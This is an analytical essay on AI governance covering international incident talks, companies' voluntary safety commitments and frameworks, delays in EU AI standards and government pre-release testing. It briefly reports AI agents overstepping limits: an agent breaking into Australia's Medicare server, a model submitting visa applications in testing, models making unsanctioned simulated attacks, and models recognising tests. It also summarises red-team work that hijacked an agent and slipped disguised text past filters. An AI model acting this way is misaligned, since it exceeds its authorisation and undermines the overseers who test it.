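The record gives less support to the claim that small groups are faster. The UN went from a resolution to a scientific report in under eleven months. The United States and China held three summits in about six months and produced a few written sentences on AI and some spoken assurances. The comparison is a little unfair, since experts can summarise research more easily than two rivals can agree on when to warn each other. But it suggests that rivalry between two states can slow talks as much as including all 193 UN members does.

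Both approaches have worked for nuclear accidents. Because each feared a surprise attack, the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl disaster reached neighbouring countries without warning, so five months later states adopted a convention, open to all, that requires a country to warn others if a nuclear accident could send significant radiation across their borders.

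AI may need a similar division. Washington and Beijing have the most reason to agree on military systems and on how to tell an accident from an attack. A duty to warn victims should cover every country, since an agent can break into a server anywhere. Such a duty is harder to make work for AI than for nuclear accidents because victims may not detect an intrusion themselves. Swedish instruments detected Chernobyl's radiation before Moscow admitted the accident, but the Australian agency did not notice the intrusion into its own server.

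The US–China channel would be strong evidence for small-group talks if the two governments published a shared definition of a serious incident, with a deadline for warnings and named offices, and then used the channel in a real case. If an American AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network and both governments later confirmed that Washington had sent a warning within two days, they would have done something no universal forum has. More rounds of talks without a definition would be evidence against small groups. A lack of public warnings would prove little either way, because both governments might prefer to keep incidents secret.

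The New York session in May 2027 is the test for the UN process that began in Geneva. Supporters of a universal forum would have a strong case if states there, including the United States and China, accepted a common definition of an incident and a duty to warn the countries affected. If the dialogue ended with a summary of views and no new mandate, the scientific panel would be the only part of the process left.

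The specialists at the July discussion doubted that the UN could achieve anything substantial unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on particular problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. If they are right, the two powers would have to agree on what counts as an incident before the UN could extend that definition to other states. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and they could start by publishing a definition there.

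## Whether companies keep the promises they make to governments

Because states have agreed on little that outsiders can check, much depends on what companies have promised. Critics suspect that companies promise only what they already do and quietly drop anything that becomes inconvenient. Researchers can partly test this by comparing each promise with what the company has published. It is much harder to tell what the company would have done if no government had asked.

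### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, four months before Bletchley, the Biden administration persuaded Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to make eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House created no mechanism to monitor whether the companies complied.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and item, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

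The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13% after only five months. The results also differed greatly by promise:

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% | Companies without such models passed automatically; the eight with them averaged 84% |
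| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported what their models can do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government |
| Testing models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the list |
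| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | The lower figure gives Palantir no points and the higher one gives it full marks; the study contains both |

Companies did well on promises that also helped them sell a product, such as reporting what a model can do, and worse on promises that required expensive work customers would never see.

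A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Wang and colleagues were also lenient in places, giving points for minimal effort even when a company did other things that worked against the same promise. Some of the commitments were so vague that nobody could say what would break them. For example, the companies committed "generally" to protecting children.

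### Who published a safety framework after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because the signatories promised a specific document, a safety framework, by the Paris summit of February 2025. Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, still had no framework in November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

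The twelve companies that published frameworks were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The remaining two companies, IBM and Samsung, appear on neither list. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and released its final version in August.

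Three in five companies kept the simplest of the Seoul promises, though some did so late. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the Code only requires a company to submit its framework to the AI Office and does not require it to publish the framework.

### How outsiders rate the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, also rated the twelve published frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0%, if it did not mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment was exemplary. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

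The table shows these ratings beside the earlier White House scores. SaferAI's ratings are much lower, mainly because it compared the companies with mature, dangerous industries, while Wang and colleagues held the companies to a minimum standard.

| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| G42 | Did not join | 24% |
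| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| xAI | Did not join | 16% |
| Magic | Did not join | 11% |
| Naver | Did not join | 10% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The frameworks were best at explaining how a company decides whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. But every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" without defining them. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

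A framework that combined the best passage from each competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. Many companies could therefore have made stronger promises by copying each other, although no company had good answers to some of the scientific questions.

These ratings have limits. SaferAI judged what companies wrote, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, placed Google DeepMind far above Meta because it considered more than the frameworks. All the scores predate Anthropic's new policy of February 2026, so the order at the top may have changed.

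*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for outside reviews because it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission such reviews. Anthropic's review would check only whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether those procedures had made its models safe.

### Promises that changed

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework, published the following month, dropped those thresholds and a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. It also changed "would" to "may" in several places.

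Google DeepMind made its thresholds vaguer too. One had covered models that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. The new version mentions only a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also allows the company to justify a release by arguing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. If every company did this, small increases in risk could add up to a large one. Ten successive releases, each 5% riskier than the last, would raise the risk by 63%.

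Neither company gave a clear justification for these changes. Anthropic did explain a more important change it made in February 2026. Version 3 of its policy removed a commitment to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, whatever its competitors did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

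The case for this revision is that a pause by one company may achieve little. If Anthropic stopped and a less careful developer reached the same capabilities two months later, the world would face the same danger and Anthropic would have less influence over it. A company that has concluded it would not stop alone should also say so, since governments might otherwise rely on it to pause.

The main objection is that the exception applies when a pause is most needed. Companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant. And its competitors can now point out that even the company with the highest-rated framework won't promise to stop.

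The revision is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic promised at Seoul. Companies there agreed not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds, and the text made no exception for close competition. Anthropic could still claim to be keeping that promise if it treated a competitor's progress as a reason to raise its thresholds.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

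On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
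2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes Trump calling the standards "morally binding". The Accord provides for no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so six companies could hire six auditors who look for different things. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the Accord.

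The Accord covers models in training, which matters because OpenAI had not yet released the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare server. But the internal team and the auditor report to the company's board, and none of the four layers would have required OpenAI to warn Australia sooner.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the Force had formally adopted its charter. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the adoption took place on 15 October and gave the Force 120 days, until 12 February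 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

At that meeting the Force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, and did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director lead a working group on the Accord, and Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other problems.

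The Force took its first "action" before it adopted a charter. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the action to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The Force's leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, but the Accord contains no penalty for it.

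### The first deadlines

On 3 December, officials and the six companies agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies are to do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Easily, if the company names the auditor |
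| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter | By reading the announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only from what the company discloses |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that also gives the end of December as the date for hiring auditors and describes "official deadlines" for four central goals. The phrase "official deadlines" sounds firmer than the White House's wording, in which the companies only "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January.

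The dates are still an improvement on 2023, when the White House set none. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The first audit has no published date, and no one has promised to make the results public. The company also pays its own auditor, as in Illinois.

### What companies would have done anyway

Wang and colleagues did not measure what the 16 companies were doing before July 2023, so their scores can't show that the commitments changed anything. Companies that joined in the first round averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were a better fit for the early group's existing business, which would mean that the White House partly recruited companies that were already behaving well.

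The evidence from Seoul is better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, so the summit did not cause those. The other nine published theirs afterwards. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not make the commitments, had published none when SaferAI carried out its ratings. Two companies are a tiny comparison group, and Chinese companies that did sign behaved no differently from those two. Still, it is unlikely that all nine would have written such similar documents within about fifteen months without an agreed deadline.

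However, the Seoul summit probably changed what companies publish more than how they develop models. The nine newcomers' frameworks scored between 8% and 24%, and part of Cohere's explains why it leaves out certain risks.

The Accord allows a fairer test, because the SaferAI ratings record what its signatories had promised beforehand. OpenAI already had a board safety committee that could reverse management's decisions, and Anthropic had already promised outside reviews. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI scored 10% or less on board oversight of risk. If these four have working committees and named auditors by February, there will be better evidence that the Accord changed their conduct than there is for the earlier promises. Even then, the companies might have acted because the summer's break-ins frightened their boards or because they expected a law.

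### Do promises lead to laws or replace them?

Supporters of voluntary commitments argue that they make later legislation easier. Lawmakers can copy a text that companies have already accepted, and a company that already complies has less reason to oppose the law. This is roughly what happened with safety frameworks. The EU's Code of Practice included them about fourteen months after the Seoul summit. California followed in September 2025 with a law that fines large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks.

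In their 2023 commitments to the White House, companies promised to develop tools that can tell whether a picture or recording came from their own system. A California law signed in 2024 requires large providers to offer such a tool for free. Legislators may not have taken the idea from the commitments, but companies that had publicly promised the tool could hardly argue that it was impossible to build.

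Laws based on companies' promises may have the same weaknesses. California required companies to publish a framework but left out the promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control. If a state fines companies for violating their own frameworks, their lawyers will prefer frameworks that are hard to violate. For example, a company whose framework says it "may" notify the police of a threat doesn't violate the framework by staying silent.

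Opponents argue that promises delay legislation by making it look unnecessary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that when Trump presented the Accord, his vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The signatories did not rule out legislation, however. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes their statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

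The Accord may not be delaying much regulation in Washington, because Trump opposed regulating AI long before anyone signed it. The argument that it delays regulation is stronger in Britain, where the AI minister has made a law depend on whether voluntary testing still protects the public.

Existing federal law gives the Accord a little force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and this might include a company that advertises audits it never commissioned. But vague promises are hard to enforce this way too.

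Clayton may also let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American stockbrokers have had such a body for decades, and it can fine them or ban them from the business. It has this power because federal law requires most brokers to belong to it and a government agency supervises it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked a decision could leave the body.

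## Whether standards can keep pace with the models

An industry body would need standards to enforce, and critics doubt that anyone can write them fast enough for frontier AI. Committees take years to reach consensus, while models change within months. A committee could also adopt a weak test too early, and companies may then keep using it for years after researchers find a better one, because the law or their customers still require it.

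Defenders of standards reply that much of a good standard doesn't depend on the latest model. A requirement to record every safety test and to name the person who can stop a release will make as much sense in five years as it does now. For the parts that change faster, companies can start working from a draft, and governments can use a code of practice, which is easier to revise. The EU is the best place to check these claims, because it passed a law that relied on unfinished standards.

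### More than three years for one standard

In May 2023 the Commission requested standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In April 2025, Kroet's *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025) reported that the work would probably take until 2026. The Commission then issued a new request with a later deadline, which was August 2025 according to European Parliament Research and August 2026 according to slides from the Council of the EU. Most of the standards missed both dates. In October 2026 companies could rely on only one harmonised standard, and the standards committee was still developing the rest.

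The committee had some good reasons for the delay. The original request came 14 months before the EU published the AI Act, so the experts began work while legislators were still changing the text. In *What happened*, a newsletter post about the delay, Adam Leon Smith adds that the committee is unusually large and diverse, and that the EU wanted standards on subjects where no state of the art existed. European standards have also been late before. Cement changes more slowly than AI, yet the revision of its standard has taken more than ten years.

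In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up the work. They let some drafts skip the final vote and asked for a small group of experts already active on the committee to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The accelerated drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS. Critics told CMS that involving fewer experts and removing steps would weaken consensus, and some of those drafting standards expected serious harm to the whole process.

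The committee did finish EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, about 41 months after the original request. Since then, companies that follow it have been presumed to conform with the Act's rules on quality management (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026).

The EU couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the existing standard on how organisations manage AI, even for quality management, which should have been one of the easier subjects. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that the standard and the AI Act differ in their aims and in what they mean by "risk". Broadly, ISO's management standards treat risk as uncertainty that affects an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people. Management standards may age slowly, as their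 defenders argue, but they can still take years to write.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The missing standards gave the EU a reason to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. It did so through the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, systems for uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement must comply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

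Companies had lobbied for more time. In IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, the industry group Chamber of Progress asked policymakers to give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". Henna Virkkunen denied that the EU was backing down and said in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* that standards and guidelines should be in place before the high-risk rules apply.

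The Commission originally wanted the high-risk rules to start only once standards or other support tools were ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to *AI governance*, a guide by the software company WunderGraph. Fixed dates are probably the better choice, because companies could otherwise have postponed their duties by slowing the committee. But they leave little room for further delays. If the remaining standards appeared at the end of 2026 and the Commission took eleven weeks to approve them, as it did with EN 18286, companies would have about eight and a half months to apply them to hiring software.

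The Omnibus did not change the duties of frontier developers, because it left the rules for general-purpose models as they were. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause.

By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research. It points developers to the Code of Practice instead. The Code appeared less than a year after the AI Act, which supports the claim that codes can be written quickly. The Code probably also helped the EU avoid postponing the duties for these models too, since developers could not easily argue that they lacked guidance on how to comply. If the Commission requested standards for these models in January 2027 and they took as long as EN 18286, the first would take effect in June 2030.

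### How long a test lasts

A test for frontier models can become useless much sooner than that. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the best models. This took about 14 months, so almost three such tests could have become saturated, one after another, between the request for EN 18286 and the day it took legal effect.

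The two scores are not fully comparable because *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors that had affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. But these changes explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been unsolvable, the best score on the other 29 would have been only about 9%.

The errors also show how a standard could lock in a weak method. If a committee had written the original 50 problems into a standard in July 2025, with the usual review after five years, developers would have had to keep using the faulty ones. By the second year, the best models would have solved nearly all the sound ones. Epoch AI could correct its test within eleven months because it didn't need the consent of 34 national standards bodies.

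Like mathematics problems, tests of what AI agents can do become too easy as models improve. METR, like UK AISI, estimates the longest tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take an expert, but it uses a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a standard required extra safeguards for models that could complete 40-hour tasks, METR could not reliably tell which models qualified. UK AISI also has too few long tasks in its cyber tests.

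Longer tasks are expensive to create because people usually have to attempt them first. If three experts each tried 100 tasks of 40 hours, they would need 12,000 hours in total, or six to seven years of full-time work for one person. More experts could share the work, but many with the right skills already have well-paid jobs at AI companies.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted 143 members on the European AI standards committee. Of these, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% represented civil society, according to *Big Tech’s influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission disputes that industry dominates the committee, citing a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more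 than half.

Both figures may be accurate. The people who answered the questionnaire may not be typical of the committee, and some "independent" experts may be consultants whom the campaigners counted as industry. Outsiders can't easily check, because the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the Commission has no official statistics.

The number of experts may matter less than how much of their time employers can pay for. If an expert costs €100,000 a year and spends half her time on one standard for 41 months, her employer spends about €170,000 on that work. That is a small expense for a large technology company, but it is nearly half of the €366,000 that the EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation in an average year for all its standards work. The Commission says EU grants cover most of such groups' costs, but admits that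 long procedures and the expense still make it hard for them to take part.

Smaller groups do have some influence. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on quality and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.

Critics object that companies are drafting the rules that will apply to them. This matters more for harmonised standards than for ordinary ones, because a company that follows a weak harmonised standard still gets the presumption of conformity. The Commission replies that the committee needs people who know how to build AI systems. Strict conflict-of-interest rules, like those for the Commission's own expert groups, would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider.

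The Commission also checks the draft standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts for the AI Act and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements. The Commission can't rewrite a standard's technical content, but it can refuse to give the standard legal effect. It could then write its own "common specifications", although as of February 2026 it had no plans to do so. Refusing will become harder as the December 2027 deadline approaches, because companies would have nothing else to follow.

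The Commission's reply is a good argument for keeping industry experts on the committee, but not for keeping their employers secret. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this problem with the Commission's president in April 2026. She called the lack of public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership a significant issue, because harmonised standards are part of EU law (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

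The Commission had argued that drafts are not yet law, and that publishing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. These arguments may justify withholding the drafts, but disclosing who employs the writers would not stop anyone from buying a standard.

Industry influence would be harder to limit in a committee on frontier models, because few people outside the developers have tested these models. Working faster could make this worse, because the 2025 shortcut relied on experts who were already active, and their employers are probably more likely to be able to spare them. A frontier committee would need testers from bodies such as UK AISI and METR, who would have to take time away from testing.

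### What a committee could write now

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires tests that others can reproduce and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. A standard could meet these conditions today for some parts of frontier safety, including the number of attempts in a test. Suppose a model succeeds in 40% of its attacks on a simulated network. A laboratory that makes only ten attempts has about a one-in-three chance of measuring a success rate that is off by at least 20 percentage points. With 100 attempts, it would almost never be that far off. A standard could set a minimum number of attempts and require a margin of error, whichever network the testers use. More attempts would take more computing time, but two laboratories that tested the same model would be much more likely to agree.

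The table gives a rough judgement of what is ready.

| Part of frontier safety | Ready for a standard? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Yes | A company can always record what happened, when it noticed and whom it told |
| Records of tests | Yes | Testers can state the model version, tools, attempts and computing time for any model |
| Protection of model weights | Mostly | Many security measures are well established, but protection against the most capable states is still uncertain |
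| Tests of cyber skills | Only the method | Rules for attempts and scoring can last, but testers must be able to replace the tasks |
| Tests for biological and chemical weapons | Partly | Testers can repeat a set of questions, but they don't know how much a high score would help a novice in a laboratory |
| Loss of control | No | Some models recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may not continue outside it |

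Records and incident reports are the best place to start because they would remain useful if every current test became obsolete. The Medicare breach involved a new kind of agent, but a standard written years earlier could still have specified what to include in OpenAI's warning to Australia, even if it couldn't have forced the company to send the warning sooner.

For cyber skills, a testing body could maintain the test tasks and replace them whenever the best model solved, say, 80% of them. The committee would then have to revise the standard only when the method itself failed. Developers couldn't see the tasks in advance, so they would have to trust the body to choose fair ones. They already trust UK AISI in this way when they give it access to their models.

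Committees should be slower to write pass marks for dangerous capabilities. If a standard allowed the release of any model that solved fewer than half of a set of questions about weapons, developers would have a legal argument for releasing a model that scored 49%, even if chemists later found that the questions left out the hardest steps in making a weapon. Better research could eventually show what such a score means for the risk of an attack, but not how much risk the public should accept. Engineers on a standards committee have no better claim to decide that than anyone else.

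## Whether government tests matter without power over release

In Britain and the United States, the developer decides what happens when a model does badly on a government test, because voluntary agreements give the testers no veto over release.

In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked what the British government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a model if UK AISI found a serious risk that it would help people make weapons of mass destruction. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, named no such power in his written answer. He pointed to the institute's partnership with developers and to laws for particular sectors, such as the Procurement Act 2023, which lets officials keep risky suppliers out of public contracts. A ministry can therefore refuse to buy a dangerous model but can't stop the company from selling it to others.

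Supporters of this arrangement think that testers rarely need power over release. Developers don't want criminals to abuse their products, and they would rather hear about a flaw privately from an official than read about it in a newspaper. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the institute works with developers to find vulnerabilities and fix them before wide use. If a company won't listen, the testers can publish their results and let customers and ministers judge for themselves.

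Critics answer that testers who need a company's goodwill will choose their words carefully, and that the company will act only when it has little to lose by doing so. Some members of the British government seem to share this doubt. DIGIT reported in July 2026 that the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, planned to say in a speech that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Her draft called for binding international guardrails, which could include more rigorous tests before release.

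If the supporters are right, some companies should have made expensive changes after a government test, such as postponing a launch, whereas the critics would expect most changes to have cost little.

### What developers changed after a test

The best-documented cases come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2025. The American centre, then called CAISI, had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers combined these flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take over a user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day.

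In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the internal models that monitor for misuse. The testers sent more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, how it enforced its rules, or how it trained its filters. The two sides did not tie this work to any single launch, so they could avoid deciding whether to postpone one.

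Both government bodies also tested several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests to Anthropic's models. In one attack, the testers disguised harmful text so well that the filters missed it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company then redesigned its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. This is probably the most expensive change a developer has publicly credited to a government test.

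In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had used early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models did.

| What the testers examined | What the government side says | What the developer confirms |
|---|---|---|
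| Security of ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | The companies described concrete improvements | Two flaws, which it repaired within one business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, 2025 | Testers helped to find and remedy vulnerabilities | Changes to the product, enforcement and filters |
| Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Testers helped to find and remedy vulnerabilities | A redesign of the safeguards |
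| Mythos and Fable, 2026 | Early access helped to identify risks | No specific repair known |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulations, 2026 | Unsanctioned attacks were more frequent than in earlier models | No specific repair known |

NIST and AISI don't independently confirm the companies' accounts of the 2025 cases. Both refer readers to the companies' blog posts for details of the improvements, and CyberScoop based its news report on the same posts. The evidence therefore consists of two companies' descriptions of their own repairs. The companies had little reason to invent flaws in their products, so the flaws were almost certainly real. But the posts may leave out findings the companies ignored, since they had little reason to publicize them.

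No finding by either body is publicly known to have delayed a release or made a company remove a feature. Such cases may exist, since the talks are confidential and companies rarely explain late launches. Still, the confirmed changes all let the company sell its product as planned, as the critics would expect. Supporters can fairly reply that the public needs repaired safeguards, and that delay is only a means to that end. This is a good answer when engineers can repair the problem, but a poor one for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards after downloading them.

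Testing can also help people who have no influence over the developer. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its best-defended simulated network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A bank can act on that advice whether or not OpenAI changes anything. Publicity is less useful against biological weapons, because a hospital can update its software in a day but can't immunise its patients that quickly.

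The American export restrictions on Mythos and Fable showed in June 2026 how quickly legal power can work. Anthropic disabled both models because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, according to the University of Surrey. One speaker in the Lords debate said that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. But the restrictions were based on export law and were not tied to a test with a published standard. Americans also lost access to the models, although the order was not meant to restrict them.

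### How Washington interrupted British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic's announcement said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to give more partners access. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not been given the model. But he added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

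On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week, presenting the institute to the UN General Assembly as a future leader in AI safety. British officials played down the effect and said they were working closely with Washington, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

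*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) appeared two days after both companies launched new models. Kelly counted Anthropic's launch as the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model. However, neither company confirmed whether UK AISI had received the new models before launch.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer American position on international AI safety. The next day Narayan announced that Britain had worked with the US government to keep its early access. The two newspaper reports came 17 days apart, but the interruption itself was less clearly defined, because Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September and UK AISI kept access to some models throughout.

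Much of this story rests on people who did not give their names:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The White House asked both companies to withhold new models | An unnamed US official and another unnamed source told Politico; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director | Unnamed sources in Politico |
| Washington wanted to secure American systems first | An unnamed senior US official |
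| UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete, in his letter |
| Anthropic withheld it because of the request | Nobody on the record; Politico wrote only that the company appeared to have agreed |
| OpenAI followed the request | Nobody; the company declined to comment |
| Britain has regained early access | Narayan, in a public speech; the White House and both companies did not respond to Reuters |

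CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies the two kinds of source behind the first claim, and Stan's (2026) *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* shows who responded to which news organisation. Britain publicly announced the end of the interruption, so the request was very probably real, but the motives for it are less certain.

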